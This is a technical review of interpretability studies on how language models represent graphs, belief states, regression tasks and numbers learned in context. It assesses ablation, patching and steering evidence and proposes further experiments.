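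Ransome then combined this with head ablation. Removing the top 32 "copy heads", apparently the previous-token heads, reduced the score to 28%. Removing the three dimensions as well reduced it to 20%, close to the 18.8% that Ransome gives for chance. The effects of removing heads and dimensions also added up when only the top two heads were removed. Ransome concludes that the layout is a significant part of how these heads help the model, but not all of it. The post misreports one of Arditi's results, saying that the loss of induction heads destroyed the grid when the grid survived.

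The random subspace is a weak control because removing it takes away much less of each word's vector. Removing a random three-dimensional subspace takes away on average 3/4,096, or 0.07%, of a vector's squared length. If the layout's directions are combinations of 16 word vectors at right angles to one another, removing three such directions takes away on average 3/16, or 19%, of the squared length of each word's vector, about 256 times as much. Real word vectors are not exactly at right angles, but the comparison shows how the removal could hurt a circuit that only has to recognise the current word. The added damage after removing two heads is also unsurprising, because other heads can still mix neighbouring words.

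### Two competing graphs

Kowalyshyn and colleagues used prompts from a grid and a ring, both with 16 words, to test whether Llama-3.1-8B recognises which kind of graph it is reading. They first fitted a model of belief to its accuracy. In this model, accuracy rises along an S-shaped curve as evidence accumulates, starting from an initial bias

$$b_k = b_0 - \lambda\, C_k$$

where $C_k$ is the number of bits needed to list the graph's edges. The grid has 24 edges and the ring 16, at 4 bits each, so their complexities are 96 and 64. The fit gave a positive $\lambda$, meaning that the model started with a stronger bias against the grid. Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that a copying circuit has no reason to treat the two graphs differently and should give a $\lambda$ near zero.

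With only two graphs, though, $\lambda$ is the difference between their biases divided by 32, so anything that makes grids harder than rings could produce it. Copying could also produce it, because a long walk spreads its steps over 48 directed transitions on the grid but only 32 on the ring, so each ring transition appears 1.5 times as often. A head that copies more reliably after more repetitions would learn the ring sooner. In one of the two vocabulary conditions, the fit also put $b_0$ at the edge of its allowed range, which makes the estimate of $\lambda$ less reliable.

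#### Patching the final state

The causal tests provide more direct evidence. Kowalyshyn and colleagues paired a grid prompt with a ring prompt that ended in the same word. They scored the output by the average logit of that word's grid neighbours minus the average logit of its ring neighbours. Then they ran the ring prompt again, replacing the vector at the final position with the one from the grid prompt, and calculated

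$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{ring}}}{\Delta_{\text{grid}} - \Delta_{\text{ring}}}$$

For example, if the score is 3 on the grid prompt and −2 on the ring prompt, a patched score of 1 gives an effect of 0.6. Over 200 pairs of 1,400-token prompts, the effect was 0.60 at layer 16, 0.86 at layer 26 and 0.99 at layer 30.

The last figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The vector at the final position determines the next-word probabilities, so replacing it after the last layer would give exactly 1 whether or not the model uses the graph-shaped representation. The layer 16 result is more informative because it shows that much of the preference is already present halfway through the model. But the inserted vector may contain successors that induction heads copied from the grid prompt.

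Kowalyshyn and colleagues tried to rule this out by looking separately at "held-out" neighbours, which are grid neighbours whose edge never appeared in the ring prompt. The logit contrast for these words was −2.8 after patching at layer 16, but rose to 0.5 at layer 26 and 2.0 at layer 30. They take this as evidence that patching transfers more than local transitions. But the edges were missing only from the ring prompt. Each directed transition appeared about 29 times on average in the grid prompt, which supplied the vector, so the vector could still have carried local transitions copied from there.

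#### Steering with one direction

Steering transfers much less information. Kowalyshyn and colleagues averaged the final-position vectors from 1,000 grid contexts and 1,000 ring contexts, subtracted the ring average from the grid average, and added multiples of the difference to new ring prompts. The table gives the share of the gap between ring and grid scores that this closed, averaged over layers 20 to 28 and 500 prompt pairs:

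| Strength | Grid-minus-ring vector | Random vector of equal length | Vector from shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −0.192 | 0.016 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.087 | 0.001 | −0.002 |
| 5 | 0.449 | 0.019 | −0.006 |

The random vector tests whether adding any vector of the same length would have the same effect. For the other control, Kowalyshyn and colleagues shuffled the grid and ring labels before computing the averages, so the resulting vector should contain no systematic difference between the graphs. Both controls had effects near zero. The shuffled-label control is weaker than it seems, because the difference between the averages of two randomly mixed groups is usually short, and the researchers do not mention rescaling it. The random vector partly makes up for this because it has the same length as the vector being tested.

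The reversal at negative strengths and the failure of the random vector are good evidence that the direction influences which graph the model follows. But the direction is an average over many current words, so it mainly encodes the kind of graph rather than a word's position on it. Held-out neighbours were also hard to influence with this vector. Such a direction could switch the model between two sets of copied transitions without the model using a graph-shaped representation.

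### Using the graph for another task

One-step prediction is a poor test of whether a model uses its graph-shaped representation, because the model can succeed by copying from earlier in the walk. Lepori and colleagues asked whether models could take what they had learned from a walk and use it in a different part of the prompt. They call a representation deployable in a context if it causally affects the model's response there, and inert if it does not.

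#### Delaying the prediction

Their first experiment changed only where the model had to answer. In one condition, the walk was part of the model's unfinished response, and the next word followed directly. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, so a few formatting tokens separated it from the answer. They used the same four Gemma-3 and OLMo-2 models and the same grids and lines as in their replication of the layout, with 1,000 placements of the words for each.

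Models reliably continued the walk when the next word followed directly but struggled after the delay. The layouts were about equally good in both conditions, though slightly better in the delayed one. Extending the walk to 1,500 tokens did not help.

This fits an induction circuit because the current token after the delay is a formatting marker, so the model would have to retrieve the last word of the walk before it could look up a successor. The model also failed to use transitions it could have copied, so the failure isn't specific to the layout.

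#### Following a rule on the graph

The second task, which Lepori and colleagues call adaptive world modelling, adds a few word pairs after the walk. Each pair follows the same rule, such as "move two places down", and the model has to apply the rule to a new word. When the rule is a two-place move, the two words in a pair never appear side by side in the walk.

The same four models did poorly. Their best results included about 40% accuracy on the 4×4 grid, for both one-place and two-place rules. Picking any neighbour that appeared in the walk would score 33.3% on the one-place rule. On the two-place rule, a model could instead eliminate words already used in the prompt. Only eight words on this grid have another word two places below them, and the prompt shows six of these pairs. Those pairs use 12 of the 16 words and the question uses another, so guessing among the remaining three would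 also be right a third of the time.

The rule was only part of the models' difficulty. When Lepori and colleagues listed each word's coordinates in the prompt, accuracy was much higher, and some models exceeded 75% on the 4×4 grid. The words' vectors also matched the graph less well in the example pairs than in the walk, so the layout had evidently not carried over fully to the pairs, where the models needed it.

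Lepori and colleagues then tested four reasoning models from 2025, which write out intermediate steps before answering: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some did much better on lines, but accuracy collapsed on grids, even though both Gemini models were almost perfect when the prompt gave the coordinates. Hints about the size of the grid improved the results but didn't make them perfect. Newer models may well do better.

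Lepori and colleagues inferred that the layout was "inert" in these experiments from the models' poor performance, and did not test this by removing or changing the layout. A model could use its layout and still fail because it could not combine the layout with the rule.

#### Demonstrations from other graphs

*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, by Matsutani and colleagues, shows that the failure depends partly on the prompt. After a walk of 48 to 80 fruit names, the model had to move two places to the right in the graph. The prompt included up to 32 demonstrations before the question, each with its own walk, example pairs and answer. The demonstrations used the same shape of graph but placed the words differently, so the model could not copy an answer from them.

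More demonstrations raised accuracy on all five graphs for Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, with diminishing returns. Demonstrations from graphs of a different shape also helped. Lepori and colleagues had tried a similar approach without success, but they used only three demonstrations, all with the same placement of words.

The demonstrations did not improve the layout of the words in the final walk. Matsutani and colleagues trained a linear probe to recover which words were neighbours, and found that its performance and the normalised Dirichlet energy hardly changed with the number of demonstrations. But probes trained on prompts with demonstrations largely failed on prompts without them, so the demonstrations did change where the graph information was located in the residual stream. In the middle and later layers, attention from the last position also shifted from the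 example pairs towards the walk.

To test whether the model used the graph information, the researchers removed the probe's directions from the vectors for the words in the walk, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated the process up to 20 times. For comparison, they removed the same number of unrelated directions and changed the vectors by the same amount. Matching the size of the change makes this a better control than an unadjusted random subspace. Removing the graph information did relatively more harm when the prompt contained demonstrations.

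The experiment still does not completely isolate the effect of the map. Matsutani and colleagues acknowledge that their control does not cover other task-relevant information, and that some of the improvement in accuracy comes from shortcuts such as eliminating candidate words. They also have not shown that the shift to new directions makes the information usable. Even so, this is the best evidence that a model can use a graph learned from its prompt for something other than predicting the next step of the walk. Copying twice in a row could find words two steps away, but it would not determine which of them lies to the right.

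### Why the results are compatible

The studies seem to disagree partly because their interventions change different things, and each affects more than its intended target.

| Study | What the experimenters changed | What else the change could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Arditi | Outputs of up to 32 heads | Previous-word traces as well as the grid |
| Park and colleagues | Two or three directions at the last word | Which word the vector resembles |
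| Ransome | Three directions | The words' own vectors |
| Kowalyshyn and colleagues, patching | The whole vector at the last position | Everything there, including copied successors |
| Kowalyshyn and colleagues, steering | One direction at the last position | Which set of transitions the model copies |
| Matsutani and colleagues | A probe's directions throughout the walk | Other information in the same directions |

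If induction circuits make most of the one-step predictions and recognise words by vectors that neighbour mixing has altered, removing the induction heads would hurt accuracy but leave the grid visible, as Arditi found. Changing the grid's directions would still alter the predictions, as in the experiments by Ransome and by Park and colleagues, because the same directions help to identify words. Patching would transfer the copied successors. These circuits would help little with a two-place rule, which fits the poor results that Lepori and colleagues obtained.

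These findings neither require nor rule out a component that uses the layout as a map. There is strong evidence that the model makes one-step predictions mostly by copying, but only weak evidence that the grid has no effect. The gains from demonstrations suggest that whether the model uses the graph's shape may also depend on the task, since it could ignore the shape while continuing a walk and use it when a later question requires it.

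### An experiment that could separate the accounts

A decisive test would need predictions that the model cannot make by copying, and a way to change the layout without disturbing the copying circuit. The hidden grid in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* is a good starting point because each node can produce several words. Suppose one node can produce "rain" and a neighbouring node can produce "fork". The experimenter could write a prompt in which "fork" never follows "rain", but other words from the two nodes often follow one another. Under the graph, "fork" would be a valid successor of "rain", but the prompt would contain no such pair to copy.

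The experimenter would next move the final word's vector to another place in the layout, as Park and colleagues did, while keeping the induction heads' attention weights at their values from the unedited run. The vectors at earlier positions would also stay the same, so these heads would copy almost exactly what they copied before. As a control, the experimenter could move the vector the same distance along later principal components of the word vectors, which help to identify the words but do not show the graph's shape.

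If the model predicts from the layout, it should switch to the new node's neighbours for both seen and unseen transitions. If the layout is only a by-product, neither kind of prediction should change more than in the control. Under the parallel account, predictions for unseen transitions should follow the new position, while those for seen transitions should stay mostly the same. Removing the induction heads should then damage predictions for seen transitions much more than those for unseen ones.

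The main practical difficulty is finding all the copying heads. Some match similar words as well as identical ones, and any heads the experimenter misses could respond to the edited vector and make the layout look more useful than it is.

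## How representations track evidence as the context grows

A class mean averages over many occurrences of a word, so it doesn't show how the residual stream changes from one text position to the next. Each new token is evidence about what will follow. To test whether a model tracks this evidence, researchers compare its vectors at each position with the conclusions of an ideal observer who knows the process that generates the text.

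Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it repeatedly. The first coin lands heads 80% of the time and the second 20%. After one head, the observer should give the first coin a probability of

$$\frac{0.5 \cdot 0.8}{0.5 \cdot 0.8 + 0.5 \cdot 0.2} = 0.80$$

A second head raises this to $0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94$, while a tail instead would return it to 0.50. The observer's belief state is the pair of probabilities for the two coins, such as (0.94, 0.06).

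With a fixed coin, only the numbers of heads and tails matter. If the hidden state can change, their order matters too. Suppose someone swaps the coins with 10% probability between tosses. The probability that the first coin is in use is then 0.42 after a head followed by a tail, and 0.58 after a tail followed by a head. The two differ because recent tosses are stronger evidence about the current coin.

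A hidden Markov model describes processes of this kind. At each step it moves between hidden states and produces a token, with fixed probabilities. Let $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ be the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ and producing token $x$. An observer with belief $\eta$, written as a row of probabilities, updates it by

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The denominator rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to one.

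### Beliefs as points in a triangle

With two hidden states, every belief is a point on a line segment between certainty in one state and certainty in the other. With three states, the beliefs fill a triangle, with certainty at the corners and equal probabilities at the centre. These shapes are called simplices.

The standard test case is a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. In one version, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then produces the new state's own letter with probability 0.85 and each other letter with probability 0.075. The beliefs after a few short contexts are:

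| Context | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| AA | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| AB | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| BA | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.05 |

Each letter maps the whole triangle to a smaller, distorted triangle nearer that letter's corner. The belief after a long context is the last letter's map applied to the previous belief. The full set of beliefs is therefore a fractal, made up of three distorted copies of itself, each containing three smaller copies, and so on.

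### Finding the fractal in the residual stream

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether this shape appears inside a transformer. They trained a small model, with four layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream, to predict the next letter of Mess3 sequences. The model never saw the hidden states. They then ran it on every possible sequence up to its limit of ten tokens, calculated the ideal observer's belief at every position, and fitted a linear map

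$$b \approx W h + c$$

from the final layer's residual-stream vector $h$ to the belief $b$. The mapped points closely reproduced the fractal.

They ran several controls to test whether a linear map from 64 dimensions to a triangle was flexible enough to produce almost any shape. When they fitted the map on 20% of the data and applied it to the other 80%, the error was about the same. When they assigned the beliefs to the wrong sequences, the map sent every point to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, and the fit improved as the model's predictions did.

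A drawback of Mess3, however, is that a model that predicts the next letter perfectly has all the information in the belief state, whether or not it tracks hidden states in any deeper sense. This is because the probability that the next letter is A equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the current probability of state A, and the same holds for B and C.

Shai and colleagues addressed this with a second process, which produces two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ. For an observer who knows where each group of three starts, the second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit was, but the observer must remember the first bit to predict the third. So different beliefs can give the same next-token prediction. Distances between the model's representations matched distances between beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$) much better than they matched distances between next-token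 predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$).

For this process, the belief geometry appeared only when the researchers joined the vectors from all the layers, not in any single layer. This makes sense for a transformer, because the final layer only has to predict the next token, and later positions can retrieve other information from earlier layers through attention. But joining four layers gives the regression at least 256 inputs per sequence, and at most 512 ten-bit sequences can occur under these rules. So a held-out test would matter more here than for Mess3, but the researchers describe one only for Mess3.

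A model can predict perfectly without representing beliefs linearly, so the linear form is a finding about training. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that solves the three-bit task without a linear representation of the beliefs. They also acknowledge that they did not test how their models update beliefs. Their linear map is a probe, so it does not show that the model uses the fractal. A full simplex for natural language would need far more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a language model could hold only a compressed version.

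### Why predictions improve with context

Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, argue that some in-context learning follows from the training objective alone. The training loss is a sum over positions, and at position $\ell$ its average cannot fall below $h_\ell$, the uncertainty that remains about that token once the earlier ones are known. A perfectly trained model reaches this limit at every position. If the statistics of the data do not depend on position, then

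$$h_{\ell+1} \le h_\ell$$

because an observer with one more token of context can always ignore it. A well-trained model's loss must therefore fall along the text, or at least not rise.

In the example with two fixed coins, the lowest possible loss is 1.00 bit on the first toss, 0.90 on the second and 0.86 on the third. With more tosses, it approaches 0.72 bits, the uncertainty of a single toss when the observer knows which coin it is.

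How much context is useful for prediction depends on the process that generates the tokens. For a coin of known bias, earlier tosses are useless. If the only rule is that two 1s never occur in a row, one token of context is enough. In the "Even process", the number of 1s between two 0s is always even, and additional context never becomes useless, although its benefit shrinks exponentially. Riechers and colleagues calculated the lowest possible loss at each position for these and other processes, and trained transformers on each process. The transformers' losses converged to these values during training.

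They focus particularly on data in which each sequence comes from one of several sources and never switches, such as texts that are each about either Harry Potter or Willy Wonka. The two coins are a simple case, and a few-shot prompt with a fixed task is another. For such a prompt, the belief state includes a probability for each possible task, and the mixtures of task vectors in Yan and colleagues' models closely followed these probabilities.

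The argument is sound but covers less than the paper's title suggests. It applies to sequences from the training distribution, as Riechers and colleagues say, and not to tasks absent from training. A matching loss curve shows that the model's predictions are close to ideal, but not where or in what form the model stores the evidence.

### How attention approximates the update

The exact belief update is recursive, since each belief depends on the one before. An attention layer instead processes all positions in parallel and adds up contributions from earlier tokens. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) explains how a one-layer transformer handles this mismatch on Mess3.

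They propose that attention treats each token as a separate piece of evidence. If $S_d$ is the hidden state at the current position $d$ and $z_s$ is the token at position $s$, the approximate belief is

$$\Pr(S_d) + \sum_{s=1}^{d}\left[\Pr(S_d \mid z_s) - \Pr(S_d)\right]$$

The first term is the belief without any context. Each term in the sum is the correction that one token would justify if it were the only token observed. In Mess3, the correction from a token $n$ places back is $(1-3x)^n$ times as large as the correction from the current token, where $x$ is the probability of moving to each other state. The example in the paper uses $x = 0.15$, so the factor is 0.55 for the previous token and 0.30 for the one before that. Each state produces its own letter with probability 0.6 in this version. The probability of state A then comes out as follows:

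| Context | Exact update | Sum of separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| AA | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| AAA | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| a long run of As | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| AB | 0.32 | 0.35 |

The sum is too high because it counts each A as fresh evidence, even when earlier As have already made state A likely. In Shai and colleagues' version of Mess3, where the letters are more informative, the sum after two As would be 1.29, but a probability can't exceed 1. This fits Piotrowski and colleagues' finding that the formula matches their models best when each state produces its own letter with probability between 0.2 and 0.6.

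The parts of the attention head correspond closely to the formula:

- The value vectors, after multiplication by the output matrix, form three clusters, one for each letter, which point towards the corners of a triangle. They determine the direction of each correction.
- The attention weights depend almost entirely on distance and shrink by about $1-3x$ with each step back. They determine its size.
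- Attention weights must sum to one, so the first token receives an unusually large weight when there is little else to attend to. Its value vector is correspondingly shorter, which keeps the correction at roughly the right size.

Adding these vectors produces a fractal after the attention layer, but it differs from the one formed by the exact beliefs. The MLP then bends and stretches it into something close to the exact fractal. Because the MLP processes each position separately, it can correct the overcounting only by using information that attention has already collected at that position. Piotrowski and colleagues do not have a full mathematical account of this step.

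When $x$ exceeds one third, the process tends to change state at every step and $1-3x$ becomes negative. At $x = 0.45$ it is −0.35, so an A one place back is evidence against state A, and an A two places back is weak evidence for it. The sign keeps alternating with the distance between tokens. One head cannot reproduce this alternation because attention weights cannot be negative, and models with a single head represented the beliefs incompletely and made worse predictions. In models with two heads, the value vectors for the same letter pointed in opposite directions, and the heads together produced the alternating signs.

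The formula predicts the attention pattern and the value vectors as well as the shape that forms after the attention layer, so this is more than a probe result. But the researchers did not alter these parts in a trained model to see how its predictions change. Comparing one head with two shows that the model needs a way to subtract, though a second head also adds other kinds of capacity. Mess3 is an easy case for a fixed attention pattern because every letter is equally informative. In ordinary text, a word's relevance depends on which word it is, so attention has to depend on content as well as distance.

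### Regression on unfamiliar inputs

A model trained on one process might track evidence only for that process, or it might acquire a general method. Researchers often study this with linear regression. Each prompt contains pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, with $y_i = w^\top x_i$ for a hidden weight vector $w$, and the model must predict $y$ for a new $x$. The textbook method is ordinary least squares, which picks the $w$ with the smallest total squared error. In 2023, Akyürek and colleagues showed that a transformer could in principle run gradient descent on such problems, and von Oswald and colleagues found that trained transformers without MLPs learned parameters similar to ones that implement it. These and related results led researchers to suggest that transformers learn in context by running a standard regression algorithm.

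Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, restricted the training data to test whether a transformer learns least squares in context. The 20-dimensional training inputs all lay in the same 10-dimensional subspace, while test inputs came from that subspace, from the 10 dimensions orthogonal to it, or from the whole space. Least squares works equally well in any subspace once there are enough examples. The transformer did well on inputs from the training subspace but badly on the others, even with 40 examples in the prompt. It also did worse than least squares applied only to the part of each input that lay in the training subspace.

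#### The spectral signature

To compare how the model represents familiar and unfamiliar prompts, Hill and colleagues stacked the final residual-stream vectors for all the inputs in a prompt into a matrix and computed its singular values and directions. The singular values measure how large the vectors are along each of a set of perpendicular directions, much as PCA measures variation around the mean. For familiar prompts, the first two singular values were much larger than the rest, and their directions were nearly the same in every prompt. The researchers call these two stable directions a spectral signature. For unfamiliar prompts, the singular values were more even and the directions varied from prompt to prompt.

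They fitted a region that should contain 95% of familiar prompts, based on how closely each prompt's first two directions matched a reference pair, and counted how many new prompts fell inside it:

| Training inputs | Prompts from the 10-dimensional subspace | Prompts at right angles to it |
|---|---|---|
| 10-dimensional subspace | 94% | 19% |
| All 20 dimensions | 91% | 93% |

The second model, trained on inputs from the whole space, showed the signature for both kinds of prompt, so the difference comes from training, not from the subspaces themselves.

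The signature is also closely related to the output. In familiar prompts, the first two directions accounted for about 90% of the squared length of the vector the model uses to read off its answer, compared with 35% in unfamiliar prompts. Guda found almost the opposite in language models, where the directions of greatest variation are nearly perpendicular to the output direction. The difference is understandable because a regression model outputs only one number.

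Hill and colleagues also report that prompts with a stronger signature had lower errors. But they combined familiar and unfamiliar prompts, which differ in both signature strength and error, so the correlation could arise even if signature strength didn't predict error within either group.

#### What this implies about least squares

The results rule out that these transformers run least squares as a general procedure for any input, but they are less decisive about familiar prompts. Hill and colleagues point out that even on those, least squares was more accurate by several orders of magnitude once the prompt had enough examples. However, the main experiments had no noise, so least squares eventually finds the exact weights and its error is close to zero. A network that approximates the same calculation would still have a much larger error.

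A model that fails on new inputs could still be running a regression algorithm on a learned encoding of them. If every training input lies in one subspace, training does not teach the model to encode other directions correctly, so any later calculation on inputs outside that subspace would receive a distorted encoding.

The researchers found very similar results when they restricted the weight vectors $w$ instead of the inputs. An ideal observer with the same training would also fail on any $w$ outside the training subspace, because it would assign that $w$ zero probability. The failure is therefore evidence against the model using least squares, but it is expected from a model that tracks evidence about the tasks in its training data. For ordinary prompts without noise, with weights drawn evenly from all directions, the ideal observer's best estimate is the same as the least-squares answer,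 so accuracy on familiar prompts cannot distinguish the two explanations.

### When paths through the residual stream straighten

Nobody knows the hidden process behind ordinary text, so researchers cannot calculate the ideal beliefs for a pretrained language model. They can still measure the path its vectors follow from token to token, as *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* does for Gemma-2-27B. The hypothesis is that the model straightens these paths, which lets it predict the next token by continuing the line.

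For vectors $x_k$ at successive positions in one layer, let $v_k = x_{k+1} - x_k$ be the step from one position to the next. The curvature is the angle between two consecutive steps,

$$c_k = \arccos\left(\frac{v_{k+1}\cdot v_k}{\lVert v_{k+1}\rVert\,\lVert v_k\rVert}\right)$$

averaged over the sequence. It is 0° for a straight path, 90° for a right-angled turn and 180° for a reversal. Straightening is the curvature in the first layer minus the curvature in a later one. The measure therefore follows a path across text positions and then compares layers.

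Two further measures use the variances $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ of the path along its principal components. The effective dimensionality,

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

is 2 for two equal variances and 1.22 for variances of 9 and 1. Elongation is $1 - \lambda_2/\lambda_1$, which is 0 in the first case and 0.89 in the second. A long, thin path has low dimensionality and high elongation, though it may still double back on itself.

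#### Continuous text and walks on a grid

In 600 passages of narrative text, straightening was greatest in layers 15 to 25 and declined towards the output. Shuffling the tokens made the straightening much weaker, so it depends on token order.

The next experiment used 36 words on a 6×6 grid, with five-word test walks inserted early or late in a longer random walk. The representations' paths were 0.75 standard deviations straighter for late walks than for early ones, and they were also more elongated and had lower effective dimensionality. On the hidden grid, where each node can produce several words, paths straightened even for the withheld transitions, so copying word pairs cannot fully explain the effect.

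Across five context lengths from 64 to 1,024 tokens, straightening correlated with the logits of valid neighbours ($r = 0.99$). With only five points, any two quantities that grow steadily with context would correlate strongly. The researchers did not intervene, so it is unclear whether straighter paths improve the predictions.

Mixing neighbouring words' vectors could also straighten a path as a by-product. If a walk goes one way around a large ring of words whose original vectors are orthogonal and equal in length, the curvature is 120°. Adding the average of its two neighbours' vectors to each word's vector, as in Arditi's toy model, reduces the curvature to about 76°. A longer context gives attention heads more earlier neighbours to average over, so this effect could grow with the prompt, as the measured straightening does.

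#### Few-shot prompts

In few-shot prompts, the path of the model's representations straightened in some parts of each example but not in others. The researchers divided examples such as "Q: Latvia, A: Riga" into the question, the fixed formatting between question and answer, and the answer. As the number of demonstrations grew, the path through the formatting became steadily straighter. The path through the question became less straight after the first demonstration and then changed little. In the capitals task, the path through the answer did not change significantly, even though the researchers included only prompts that the model answered correctly. In riddles with multiple-choice answers, the path became straighter through the list of choices but markedly less straight through the answer.

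The researchers suggest that models use different methods for different kinds of prompt. Each token in a story or a walk continues what came before, and so does a repeated template. An answer is less like a continuation, because the model has to apply a relation, such as country to capital, to get from "Latvia" to "Riga". This interpretation is reasonable, but the curvature of short answers is also hard to measure. Calculating each angle takes three positions, so the curvature of a one-word answer partly reflects the tokens around it.

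Even an ideal observer's beliefs need not follow a straight path. In the example with two fixed coins, a run of heads moves the belief in one direction and the first tail moves it back, a turn of 180°, though the observer has made no mistake. Straightness may indicate that a text is easy to continue, but it does not measure how well a model has weighed the evidence.

### Slowly changing directions

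Some conclusions about a text should stay stable while individual words change. A page that is clearly a legal notice, for instance, will probably remain one for hundreds of tokens. A preliminary experiment from a 2026 forum post searched the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B for directions with this kind of stability, using 5,000 web documents.

The experimenter projected the vectors at all positions onto a direction and measured how many tokens apart two positions could be before their values were no longer clearly correlated. This distance was typically about one token for random directions and principal components. A method that searches for persistent directions found some whose values stayed correlated over much longer distances, and about 31 of these directions accounted for most of the persistence. In documents the search had not used, values along typical directions in the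 space they span stayed correlated for about 25 tokens. Shuffling the tokens removed almost all of the persistence.

These slow directions mostly seemed to track a web page's style, subject, formatting or source. They could represent a belief about what kind of document the model is reading, but a steady value is not enough to show that the model updates such a belief as evidence arrives. A better test would use texts in which a known quantity changes, such as a running count, and check whether a slow direction follows it. The experiment covered one layer of one model and did not measure how removing the directions affects the model's predictions.

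## Periodic codes for numbers in few-shot arithmetic

Language models represent numbers partly with coordinates that vary periodically with the number's size, rather than with token position or layer, so 3, 13 and 23 share the same value along some directions of the residual stream. Models learn this code in pretraining, so in a few-shot prompt such as "3 → 8, 41 → 46, 20 →", the model only has to infer the rule "add 5".

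### Numbers as angles

A code with period $T$ places the number $n$ on a circle, at the point

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right)$$

With period 10, adding 1 turns the point by 36°, so 7 is at 252° and 5 is at 180°. Their angles sum to 432°, which is a full turn plus 72°. The digit at 72° is 2, the last digit of 7 + 5 = 12.

Adding the two vectors does not add the angles. The points for 7 and 5 are $(-0.31, -0.95)$ and $(-1, 0)$, and their sum points to 216°, halfway between them, which is the angle for 6. Adding angles takes products:

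$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

and a similar formula for the sine. A model that adds in this way therefore needs a nonlinear step, which an MLP can provide.

The period-10 circle gives only the last digit, because 2, 12 and 22 all sit at 72°. The model needs a separate signal for magnitude, such as a much longer period:

| Number | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 |
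|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 144° | 72° | 7.2° |
| 12 | 0° | 144° | 72° | 43.2° |
| 13 | 180° | 216° | 108° | 46.8° |
| 22 | 0° | 144° | 72° | 79.2° |

The period-100 circle separates 2, 12 and 22, but 12 and 13 are only 3.6° apart on it, so a small error could turn one into the other. Shorter periods make neighbouring numbers easier to tell apart. If a model compares digits by dot product on the period-10 circle alone, a neighbouring digit matches 81% as strongly as the correct one. With periods 2, 5 and 10 at equal strength, the best-matching wrong digit reaches 17%.

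Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe the code in pretrained models as a helix, which advances as it turns. They conjecture that models use the helix because it tolerates errors, whereas a code that placed all numbers along a straight line would have to be extremely precise. They call the method of adding angles the Clock algorithm.

### Inferring k from demonstrations

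Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, studied prompts with five demonstrations that all add the same hidden number $k$ to the input. The inputs ranged from 1 to 100 and $k$ from 1 to 30. Llama-3-8B-instruct answered 87% of these prompts correctly. The model can get $k$ only from the demonstrations, because a new input such as "20 →" contains no information about it. In many other few-shot tasks, the new input itself hints at the task, as when a celebrity's name suggests a profession.

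To find the attention heads that carry $k$, Hu and colleagues averaged each head's output at the final arrow over 100 prompts for every value of $k$. They then added a weighted sum of these averages to the residual stream of prompts without demonstrations, about a third of the way through the network. An optimisation procedure chose weights between 0 and 1 that gave accurate answers with as few heads as possible. Of the 1,024 heads, 33 had weights above 0.2, and the rest were below 0.01. Simply adding the outputs of these 33 gave 85% accuracy. The original function vector method, which scores heads one at a time, gave 31% with the same number of heads.

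Some of the 33 heads might only convey that the answer should be a number. So the researchers replaced a head's average for each $k$ with its average over all values of $k$, which erases $k$ but keeps everything that the tasks have in common. The table shows the accuracy on prompts without demonstrations when only some heads kept their information about $k$:

| Heads that kept information about $k$ | Accuracy |
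|---|---|
| All 33 | 85% |
| Those in layers 13 and 15 | 83% |
| Three heads in those layers | 79% |
| The strongest two | 61% |
| The strongest one | 21% |
| All except those in layers 13 and 15 | 5% |

Erasing $k$ from the same three heads in ordinary five-shot prompts lowered accuracy from 87% to 43%. As a control, the researchers erased $k$ from 20 random sets of three other significant heads, and accuracy stayed at 86% or more in 95% of cases. The three heads can convey $k$ almost on their own, but other components also supply it, since a model that guessed $k$ would be right only about 3% of the time.

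The smaller Llama-3.2-3B answered only 64% of the few-shot prompts correctly. It scored 95% when Hu and colleagues instead gave it one head's average output for the right $k$, multiplied by five. The model could evidently add well once it received a strong, clean signal for $k$, so its weakness was probably in extracting such a signal from a single prompt.

### Six dimensions and their periods

Each of the three heads in the 8B model produces one average vector for each of the 30 values of $k$. In PCA, six directions accounted for 97% of the variation in these vectors. Keeping only those directions reduced accuracy from 79% to 76%.

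The coordinates along these directions rose and fell as $k$ increased. Hu and colleagues searched for sine waves that linear combinations of the six could reproduce, and found good fits at periods 2, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 50. Period 10 appears twice because a circle needs two coordinates. The four waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 all repeat after ten steps, so they can code only the last digit of $k$. The other two indicate its approximate size. Since $k$ stops at 30, the wave with period 50 completes little more than half a cycle, so calling it periodic says little more than that it changes slowly, which is enough to signal magnitude.

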